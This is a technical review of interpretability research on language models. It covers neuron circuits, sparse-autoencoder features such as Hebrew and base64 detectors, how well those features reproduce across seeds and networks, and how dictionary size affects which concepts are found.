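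Other studies have found neurons with a clear role in subject-verb agreement. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a neuron in a Gemma model that promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when negative, in both English and Spanish. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that some neurons in Pythia-1B are highly active on plural subjects but respond to singular ones much as they do to words that aren't nouns. Later in the model, one group of neurons promotes the correct verb and another seems to oppose it.

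### From Dallas to Austin

Subject-verb agreement requires only one distinction. To test a task with an intermediate step, Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Anthropic had earlier traced these steps in one of its own models, using transcoder features that span several layers.

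RelP gave high scores to 257 neurons in Llama. Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, had automatically generated descriptions of all the model's neurons. For each neuron, one language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and a second model picked the one that best helped it predict the neuron's activations. Arora and colleagues chose 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups of features in the Anthropic study. Two groups related to Dallas and to Texas, and another seemed to prompt the model to name a capital.

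The team then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant to see how the answer changed. Suppressing the two Texas neurons led the model to give the capital of another state. Scaling changed the model's first choice for five of the six groups, all except the group for the general idea of a state. One neuron was described as responding to "is" in sentences about state capitals. Changing its activation alone could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 such questions.

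The six groups give a selective picture of the circuit, because the researchers picked fewer than a tenth of the neurons, partly for having descriptions that made sense. The steering results are stronger evidence, since a sensible description alone would not make a neuron change the answer in the expected way.

### Searching a circuit for a concept

The same study combined the two approaches by searching circuits for particular concepts. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose attribution scores identified the last digit of the sum. They measured this by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An AUC of 0 is also perfect, because the neuron then always scores lower when the sum ends in the digit being tested.

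For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron had an AUC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. As a check, the team repeated the search with remainders after division by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10, the AUCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The first result is therefore unlikely to be a chance fit from searching many neurons.

They ran a similar search for languages with 54 questions about opposites, such as "What is the opposite of big?", in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons strongly distinguished one language from the others. Hebrew was not among the nine, but Arabic was. Some of the best neurons had descriptions that matched their role, while others did not:

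| Neuron | Automatic description, shortened | What the search found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, no. 10677 | "and" before lists | Sums ending in 1 | 0.999 |
| Layer 28, no. 10436 | Years, such as those ending in 7 | Sums ending in 7 | 0.990 |
| Layer 31, no. 4787 | Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes | Questions in Arabic | 1.000 |
| Layer 31, no. 747 | Korean grammatical structures | Questions in Arabic, with lower scores | 0.000 |

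A larger model can have neurons whose descriptions plainly mention Arabic, unlike the 512 neurons studied in 2023. Of the 20 neurons listed for Arabic, at least eight have descriptions that mention the language or quote an Arabic word. The neuron described as responding to Korean resembles neuron 489, which responds to a mixture of languages. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controls the language of the answer.

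However, the language test has only six questions per language. If these differ only in the word they ask about, a neuron that responds to any other word in the question would separate the languages perfectly. One of the best neurons for English has a description about the word "Answer". It would be an English neuron only if it also responded to English text without that word.

### How unclear neurons can carry a clear task

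A neuron can be hard to describe and still have a definite effect on a particular task, so the ratings and the circuits can be consistent even though they seem to conflict. For example, a reader of the description for the neuron for sums ending in 1 would expect it to respond to "and" in lists and would have no reason to connect it with arithmetic. Yet the neuron's attribution scores separate sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly.

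This is possible because a test on one task uses only a small part of the text that a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds to plural subjects and, as in the earlier calculation, more strongly to court judgments, which fill its top examples. The agreement test's sentences about secretaries and cars contain no court judgments, so in that test the neuron's activation varies only with whether the subject is singular or plural. The neuron would have one of the highest attribution scores among many thousands, but it would rate poorly as a detector of plurals in ordinary text.

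Some neurons have clearer roles than their automatic descriptions suggest. Arora and colleagues reread the top examples for the neurons in a 500-unit circuit for agreement. One neuron was described as responding to words for "qualities or categories", but its top examples were plural nouns in several languages. A better description would have shown its role without any search. By contrast, the researchers found that the neuron for sums ending in 1 was connected with addition only when they sorted the sums by their last digit.

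A few hundred neurons can therefore be enough to control a behaviour even if many of them would score badly in a blind rating. The circuit results are compatible with the ratings because a neuron can be useful for tracing what a model does without having a single meaning. However, switching off such a neuron to change one behaviour can also change others. Switching off the imaginary plural neuron would impair agreement, but it would also affect how the model handles court judgments, which the agreement test would not detect.

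### What remains in dispute

Neurons come with the model, whereas researchers have to train an SAE for every layer they want to study and keep it in memory while they trace a circuit. But Arora and colleagues admit that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. They propose grouping the neurons automatically, and an SAE's dictionary is in a sense another way of grouping them.

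SAEs also leave part of the activations unexplained. The ones for Claude 3 Sonnet failed to capture up to 35% of the variance. A circuit of neurons has no such gap, because it uses the activations that the model itself computes. In the agreement experiments, the researchers let the SAE's error join a circuit as an extra unit if its attribution score was high enough. This is fair to SAEs as a test of whether the circuit works, but the error unit has no interpretation, so an SAE circuit that includes it explains less than its size suggests. The unexplained part may be mostly unimportant detail, or it may include concepts that the dictionary failed to learn.

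SAEs still have the advantage that nobody has to name a concept in advance. A sparse probe needs examples labelled "French" or "Go", and LAPE needs a list of languages, but an SAE needs only activations. Gurnee and colleagues point out the drawback that SAE features come without meanings attached. This is not much of an obstacle for Hebrew, since a few examples make the meaning obvious. Someone could have searched for Hebrew just as easily in 2023, but only if they had already thought to look for it.

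Circuit tracing needs less advance knowledge than probing. The researchers did not have to specify Texas before running RelP, but they did need a question for which Texas mattered, and neuron descriptions good enough to recognise the Texas neurons among the 257 it returned. If every question is in English and about state capitals, neurons that matter only for Hebrew will not score highly.

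## Whether the same features return when the seed, the network or its weights change

An SAE can find a concept that nobody had thought to look for, as one did with Hebrew in 2023. But the network and the SAE both start from random weights, so the Hebrew feature could be an accident of those starting weights. To test this, researchers have retrained the network from another seed, trained new SAEs on the same network, and trained SAEs on networks with scrambled or untrained weights.

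### A second network

Bricken and colleagues trained network B, which differs from network A only in its seed, to test whether the same features return. A feature found in both A/1 and B/1 has appeared twice even though the network, the SAE run and the sample of text all changed.

The directions of the two dictionaries can't be compared, because a given neuron in network A has nothing to do with the neuron of the same number in network B. The team compared activations instead. They ran both networks on the same 41 million tokens and, for each feature in A/1, looked for the feature in B/1 with the highest correlation. All four of the features they had studied in detail have a close counterpart:

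| Feature in A/1 | Correlation with its proxy | Closest feature in B/1 | Correlation between the two features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script, A/1/3450 | 0.74 | B/1/1334 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew, A/1/416 | 0.55 | B/1/1901 | 0.92 |
| DNA, A/1/2937 | 0.8 | B/1/3680 | 0.92 |
| Base64, A/1/2357 | 0.38 | B/1/2165 | 0.85 |

Each feature correlates more strongly with its counterpart than with its proxy, the rule that recognises the text from its characters. If the Hebrew feature and its counterpart shared only what the proxy captures, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with the proxy, which cannot exceed 0.55. Their correlation is 0.92, so they also agree on much of what the proxy misses. That could include the spaces and commas in Hebrew sentences, or how strongly the features respond to different Hebrew tokens. It could also include shared faults, such as weak responses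 to other scripts, since both networks learned from the same text.

These four features recur better than most. Across all features in A/1, the median correlation with the closest feature in B/1 is 0.72, so a typical feature accounts for about half of the variation in its counterpart (0.72² = 0.52). Bricken and colleagues suggest that the poorer matches arise because the two dictionaries divide up the same concepts differently, or because the networks learned different features.

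For neurons, the same comparison gives a median correlation of only 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Some of the gap is probably because each feature had thousands of possible matches, while each neuron had only 512. But neurons should also match poorly if the networks mix concepts differently. For example, both networks could represent Hebrew, Korean and citations but combine them in different neurons.

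Features in different networks that respond to the same text and favour the same tokens can still have weakly or even negatively correlated logit weights. For the two Arabic features, the correlation between the logit weights is 0.23. Both features clearly favour Arabic tokens, but these are a tiny part of the vocabulary, and the small weights on all the other tokens differ almost at random between the networks. In an extreme case, two features have activations with a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both respond to "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and both predict the full stop that follows, which is the only token with a high weight in either network.

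To measure how a feature affected prediction of the next token, the team multiplied its activation on each token by its logit weight for the token that actually came next. Features with similar activations in the two networks also tended to score similarly on this measure, so they helped predict the same tokens.

These results don't show that network B lacks a single neuron that reveals Hebrew. The team reports searching the neurons' top examples only in network A, and for the Arabic counterpart it says that the conclusion about neurons carries over by analogy. A single neuron can reveal a concept in one network but not in another. Anthropic found a neuron for base64 in earlier one-layer models with SoLU, an activation function designed to give neurons clearer meanings. In network A, the neuron closest to base64 also responds to much else.

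Public dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Gemma and Llama also contain features labelled as Hebrew, which suggests that such features are not limited to one-layer models. This evidence is weak because the labels were generated automatically. The dictionaries also don't include a search of the neurons, so they provide no evidence that single neurons fail to reveal the concept.

### How to match the features of two SAEs

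Training a second SAE on the same network is a narrower test, because the neurons and their top examples stay the same. If no neuron in a layer has Hebrew among its top examples, changing the SAE's seed won't change that. The seed can only affect whether the SAE finds a Hebrew feature.

Because both dictionaries now describe the same space, researchers can compare directions by cosine similarity. For directions of length one, this is the sum of the products of their matching entries, Σ d_j e_j. The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so researchers first have to pair them up across the two dictionaries.

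The simplest way to match features between two dictionaries is to pair each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, but two features can then end up with the same partner. One-to-one assignment avoids this by using each feature at most once, and it chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. For example, if the first dictionary has features P and Q and the second has R and S, the similarities might be 0.9 for P and R, 0.8 for P and S, 0.85 for Q and R, and 0.1 for Q and S. The simple method pairs both P and Q with R. One-to-one assignment pairs P with S and Q with R, because their total is 1.65 and the alternative's is 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the best set of pairs without trying every possibility.

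Most studies count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. That threshold is far above chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2's residual stream, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions would have a similarity of about 0.14. But matched features can still differ, since their directions can be up to about 45 degrees apart.

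### How much two runs have in common

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the features in each pair one-to-one twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

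Dictionaries of about 33,000 features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The similarities fell into two groups, close matches and poor ones, so the low percentages do not come from many matches falling just under the threshold.

In one of the two dictionaries for Pythia, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. A single run can therefore miss a concept that another run represents clearly. But both dictionaries had a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", and the similarity between those two was 0.97.

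Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of returning in each new run, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight (0.58⁸ = 0.013), so features must differ greatly in how reliably they return. The most frequently active features tended to be in all nine dictionaries and the rarest in only one, but many features found in only one dictionary were active more often than features found in all nine.

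### Which features return

With nine runs, one can only roughly estimate how reliably a particular feature returns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, halfway through the network. All of them received the same billion tokens in the same order. The researchers took one SAE as the reference and calculated, for each of its 16,384 features,

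p = (number of other SAEs with a feature at a similarity of 0.7 or more) / 95

Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if p was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable, and the average p was about 0.75. These features look much more stable than those in Paulo and Belrose's results, but the studies used different networks and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match.

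Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling, with typical automatic descriptions such as "words starting with 'wr'" or "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases and grammar, such as "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones. When GPT-5 received only the descriptions of 100 features, half of them stable, it correctly classified 88% of the features as stable or unstable.

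The researchers also removed features from the SAE's reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are less active, yet removing the unstable ones did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. But averages over ordinary text are a poor measure of how much a feature for a rare concept matters. A Hebrew feature could matter a great deal on Hebrew text and barely affect the average.

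The share of unstable features varies widely between networks and layers. In the same kind of SAE with 16,384 features, 22% of the features were unstable in an early layer of GPT-2 and 3% in a late one. The share was 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma-2 2B and 47% in the middle of Pythia-160M, where the SAE had 65,536 features.

### The kind of SAE matters

A/1 used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, but the main results of both seed studies come from TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token. Both studies found ReLU SAEs more reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. JumpReLU, one of the alternatives, learns a separate threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures.

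| SAE | Features active per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

At a similar number of active features, the ReLU SAE reconstructs the activations less well than TopK. This trade-off does not fully explain the difference in unstable features, because the second and third rows have almost the same explained variance and still differ ninefold in unstable features. However, the ReLU SAE needs almost three times as many active features to reach that level of explained variance.

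Gerasimov and colleagues think that a penalty reduces the number of nearly equivalent solutions. In the earlier example with two neurons and three feature directions, the L1 penalty determined whether the activation vector (1, 1) was represented by the first two features together or the third alone. In a TopK SAE that allows two active features, both representations are within the limit and rebuild the vector exactly. Their loss is therefore the same, so the random start can determine which one the SAE learns.

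The Hebrew feature came from the more reproducible kind of SAE. Paulo and Belrose also cite earlier work on GPT-2 in which more than 90% of the features in smaller ReLU dictionaries returned with a new seed. The 30% for Llama is therefore a poor guide to how much of A/1 would return if only the SAE's seed changed. Bricken and colleagues do not report that experiment, since their second dictionary was also trained on a different network.

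### Different directions in the same space

A feature can fail to return even though the new dictionary covers the same part of the activation space. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional part of the space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same space, but no direction in the second has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the first, so none of the features match.

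Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that the directions of unstable features change with the seed but stay largely within the same subspace. Unstable features effectively occupied fewer dimensions than an equally large set of stable ones, and the main dimensions of the unstable features from one run also accounted well for the unstable features from other runs.

The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own, while the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Features from the plane returned only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did recover a shared low-dimensional region. This shows that crowding in a small region is enough to make features unstable, but the researchers concede that some unstable features in real networks may have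 other causes.

The unstable features in GPT-2 also share a large region, effectively occupying 59% to 65% of the stream's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A researcher who knows only that a feature lies somewhere in 450 dimensions can't tell which concept it stands for. If the Hebrew feature were unstable in this way, every dictionary might preserve the information about Hebrew, but any one of them might lack a feature that responds to Hebrew alone.

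### Smaller weights and more data

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested whether features become more reproducible when training includes a penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights (L2 regularization). They trained TopK SAEs on a small Pythia model with three seeds and applied the strict test of Paulo and Belrose. With the penalty, the share of features that returned, among those still in use after training, rose from under 2% to about 35%.

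The number of reproducible features rose much less than their share did, because the penalty made about 90% of the features collapse. In one setting, the SAE without the penalty had 16,384 usable features, of which 2% (about 330) were reproducible. The SAE with the penalty had 1,699, of which 35% (about 600) were reproducible. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from arriving at a better dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones, but they did not test this.

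The collapse could be a serious drawback for rare concepts. The penalty shrinks a feature's weights at every training step, but the reconstruction error counteracts this shrinkage in a TopK feature mainly on tokens where the feature is active. A feature needed on one token in 100,000 therefore seems particularly at risk. The study does not report which concepts disappeared, so a dictionary could become more reproducible while losing features such as the one for Hebrew.

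More training data also makes features more reproducible, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They used the strict test again, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Activation vectors used for training | Features shared with the 500-million SAE, BatchTopK | Features shared with the 500-million SAE, ReLU |
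|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. The SAEs trained on 5 million vectors reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the SAE trained on 500 million, even though the BatchTopK dictionaries had almost no closely matching features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

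This experiment varies the amount of data, not the seed, and the SAEs may have started from the same random weights. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the matching features have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent weights. A shared start can make dictionaries look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed, and they think another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on this.

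More data does not make every feature reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. Rare features might benefit for longer, because the training data contains few examples of them. A concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens occurs about 50 times in 5 million tokens and 80,000 times in the 8 billion used for A/1.

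### Whether a feature for a script would return

None of these studies tests whether features for scripts such as Hebrew or Arabic are stable when only the SAE's seed changes. They might be unstable, because script features are rare and rare features return less often on average. Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling, and Hebrew text is recognisable from its characters alone. But the unstable features in GPT-2 respond to fragments such as "Tor" and "wr", which occur in many English words and which an SAE could group in many ways. Hebrew letters rarely occur outside Hebrew, so there may be fewer equally good ways to group them, which would make Hebrew features more stable.

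The best direct evidence is still the comparison between networks A and B, in which the Hebrew and Arabic features both returned with correlations above 0.9. That test changed the SAE's seed along with everything else, so the features reappeared with at least one new seed. But it was a single repetition, and it used a small ReLU dictionary and a very large amount of training data.

The GPT-2 experiment would be poorly suited to answering this question because its SAEs were trained on FineWeb, a collection of English web pages. One of its stable features responds to language names such as "Spanish" and "Arabic", but those are English words, not text in Arabic script. The nine Pythia SAEs of Paulo and Belrose would be more suitable because they were trained on text from the Pile, which contains both scripts.

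Such a test should check whether each dictionary has a feature specific to Hebrew, not just whether one particular direction returns. A second SAE could divide Arabic script among its features differently from A/1, so that no direction matched closely, and still show clearly that the layer represents Arabic. The Unicode rule from 2023 could find the candidate features automatically. The neurons are the same for all nine SAEs, so a single search of their top examples would then establish whether any single neuron in that layer reveals Hebrew.

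### Networks with scrambled or untrained weights

A feature could return in every run because it reflects the text, even if the network has learned nothing. Different tokens produce different activations even in a network with random weights, and an SAE might pick up these differences.

To test whether features depend on training or only reflect the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in network A. This kept the same numbers in each matrix but removed the structure that training had given them. They then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the shuffled network's activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as LaTeX or computer code, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for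 them. They concluded that training creates a richer structure in the activations than the text alone would.

This control is less decisive for scripts than for concepts such as legal language. Even in a shuffled network, a feature for the single token D7, the byte that begins most Hebrew letters, would be active almost only in Hebrew text, and someone reading its top examples could easily label it "Hebrew". Bricken and colleagues do not say whether the shuffled network had such a feature. However, the Hebrew feature in A/1 also makes Hebrew characters more likely to come next, and there is no reason to expect that connection in a shuffled network.

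Automatic ratings are even less reliable. As Gerasimov and colleagues recount, Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers can produce features with plausible automatic descriptions. This need not contradict the result from 2023. A feature that responds to the token "file" is easy to describe and predict, so a language model would rate it highly whether or not the network had learned anything.

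Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many features again received high automatic scores for their descriptions, so the scores could not distinguish the random network from the trained one. Reproducibility could, because very few of these features returned with a new seed. Over a wide range of similarity thresholds, most features in the random network were unstable, while the SAEs for the trained GPT-2 kept a large group of stable features.

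The result is a little surprising given the shuffled network, because one would expect features for single tokens to return in every run. But the two experiments differ in ways that might matter. The GPT-2 SAEs used TopK and were trained on the residual stream of a network with many layers, whereas the SAE for the shuffled network used ReLU and was trained on the neurons of a one-layer network. Bricken and colleagues also did not train SAEs with several seeds on the shuffled network, so it is unclear whether features from a random network would be equally unstable in a set-up like that of A/1.

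### A direction that returns without a clear meaning

Even in a trained network, a direction can return reliably without representing a concept. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda reports that nearly all of his SAE's rarest features share one such encoder direction. On one input, 95% of these features were active at once. When he trained another SAE on the same network with a different seed, its rarest features shared almost exactly the same direction. The average directions of the two sets had a similarity of 0.96.

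Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflects something real, but he could not find out what. The texts with the highest activations had no clear theme, and edits that seemed irrelevant to their meaning lowered the activation. The direction did not depend on just a few neurons, promote a small set of tokens, or relate to the layer's average activation. The features contributed little to the reconstruction. When he forced a new SAE to avoid the direction, another large group of rare features formed around a different direction.

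A reader's comment below the post offers an explanation that doesn't involve a concept. Some features prove useless during training, and the L1 penalty pushes them to be active as little as possible. A feature is inactive whenever its score, w · x + b, is zero or less, so a useless feature would move towards the direction w that minimises the average of ReLU(w · x + b). Nearly all the activation vectors lie on one side of a boundary in this direction. The direction depends on the overall shape of the data, so all the useless features would approach it, whatever the seed. If that direction were forbidden, they would move towards the next best one.

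This fits Bricken and colleagues' view that their own group of extremely rare features was a by-product of SAE training, since longer training made more of them die out completely. But two details of Nanda's SAE don't fit. Features that are becoming inactive should have unusually low offsets b, and the commenter found that Nanda's rare features did not. Such features should also become steadily rarer, whereas Nanda saw his become more common late in training. That trend is harder to interpret because he was resetting the rarest features at regular intervals.

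Whatever the cause, a test based only on recurrence would have accepted this direction. Its similarity of 0.96 between seeds is higher than the correlations for the four features in networks A and B, although the two measures are not directly comparable. The evidence that the Hebrew feature has a meaning comes from the text on which it is strongly active and the characters it makes more likely. Its return in network B shows that it was not an accident of one network or one SAE.

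## Which concepts a dictionary finds

Retraining a dictionary can measure how often a known feature returns, but it can't reveal concepts that every run misses. To look for those, researchers check whether the dictionary has a feature for each concept in a set that the model clearly represents.

### Checking a dictionary against a list

*Scaling Monosemanticity* did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features trained for that model. The researchers gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a description of each feature from text that activated it, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard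 Feynman" would barely count.

Sonnet can list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

This may understate the coverage slightly, because a borough counts as missing if its feature ranks sixth or if Sonnet describes it too broadly. The SAE may also still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for large non-capital cities and for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A similar combination could represent a borough. But someone browsing the dictionary would find no entry for that borough, much as someone reading the neurons' top examples in network A would find no Hebrew.

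### Frequency and the number of live features

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other meanings, and counted how often each name occurs in text like the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts.

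In all three dictionaries, a concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature is live if it is active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table gives the resulting thresholds, and its first row extends the rule to A/1 for comparison.

| Dictionary | Features | Live features | Even chance of a feature at roughly |
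|---|---|---|---|
| A/1 | 4,096 | 3,636 | 1 token in 3,600 |
| Sonnet, small | 1 million | 1 million | 1 token in 1 million |
| Sonnet, medium | 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 1 token in 2.7 million |
| Sonnet, large | 34 million | 12 million | 1 token in 12 million |

A concept would therefore have to be over 3,000 times as common to have the same chance of being found in A/1 as in the largest Sonnet dictionary. Arabic script, at one token in 770, is well above the threshold for A/1. The feature for "pone", the journal abbreviation, is active on about one token in 5,000, just below the threshold. Many other features in A/1 are much rarer. They are consistent with the rule, because there are so many rare concepts that a dictionary can include many of them and still miss most.

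The rule was observed in only three runs on one layer of one model. Applying it to A/1 is a guess, since A/1 reads the activations inside an MLP layer and a script covers many tokens rather than a single word. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If an SAE learned concepts in order of frequency, doubling the number of features would halve the frequency of the rarest concept included. That would explain why the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of features, but not why it is so close to one over that number.

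The count of live features is also uncertain. A feature that is active once in 12 million tokens on average would be inactive throughout a sample of 10 million about 43% of the time. Some of the 22 million features the team counted as dead in the largest dictionary may therefore represent very rare concepts.

If the rule continues to hold, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. The training data would also have to grow, and if each concept must occur a fixed number of times, it would have to grow in proportion to the number of features. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in Sonnet. They estimated that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model did. In A/1, the size of the dictionary probably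 limits which concepts are found more than the amount of data does, because a concept at A/1's threshold would occur about 2 million times in the 8 billion activation vectors used for training.

### From one base64 feature to many

A larger dictionary has features for new concepts, but it also uses several features to divide up concepts that a smaller dictionary covers with one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues compared the base64 features in three dictionaries for network A. The smallest, A/0, has 512 features, and one of them seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. A/1, with 4,096 features, has three base64 features, and A/2, with 16,384, has many more.

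Of the three features in A/1, one responds more to letters and another to digits. This split probably comes from the tokeniser, which merges neighbouring digits into one token. After a single-digit token, the next token can't be another digit, so the digit feature boosts digits much less.

The third feature, A/1/1544, at first seemed to follow no rule. Its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, provided a clue. Base64 splits every three bytes into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one character. A space is the byte 00100000, so three spaces become 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000, or 8, 2, 0 and 32. Base64 writes these numbers as I, C, A and g. When the team decoded the top examples of all three features, only those of A/1/1544 contained readable text. The feature responds to base64 that encodes ordinary characters (ASCII text) rather than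 images or other data. Few people would have thought to search a one-layer model for this distinction.

Other concepts split in the same way. A/0 has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which makes words like "denominator" more likely. A/2 has separate features for "the" in machine learning, where "dataset" may follow, and in abstract algebra, where "subgroup" may follow. In Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the next and eleven in the largest. But not every new feature in a larger dictionary comes from splitting, since the two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features with no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

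Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find. A small dictionary would summarize this set, with each of its features standing for a cluster of similar true features. The choice of dictionary size would then matter less.

### Why a larger dictionary isn't a more complete list of the same units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether some dictionary size yields a final set of features. Such a set would have to be unique, complete and atomic (no feature could be broken down further). The paper compares eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two Gemma Scope SAEs trained on a larger model.

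One test of completeness adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the added feature supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the combined reconstruction counts it twice. Testing every combination was impractical, so for GPT-2 a feature counted as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Adding such features usually reduced the error.

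Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smallest dictionary had a similarity to it of about 0.3. Where this feature was active, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary. The smallest dictionary was therefore missing something specific to that phrase, in addition to being less accurate in general.

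Size may not account for all the extra features. Two dictionaries of the same size also match only partly when trained with different seeds, so stitching together two runs of equal size would be a useful control. Whatever the cause, each of the smaller dictionaries is incomplete.

Large dictionaries have a different problem, which is that they can learn combinations of concepts instead of the concepts themselves. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. An SAE with room for nine can learn one for each combination and describe a blue square with a single feature. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, even though they contain no information that the six lacked.

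To find out whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to rebuild the first SAE's 49,152 feature directions. It had to rebuild each one from about four directions in a dictionary of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions related to science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the original from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

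The parts resembled features of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. This is strong evidence that many features in the large dictionary are not atomic, but the meta-SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein. The study covers only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Sonnet. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a final set of units exists, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

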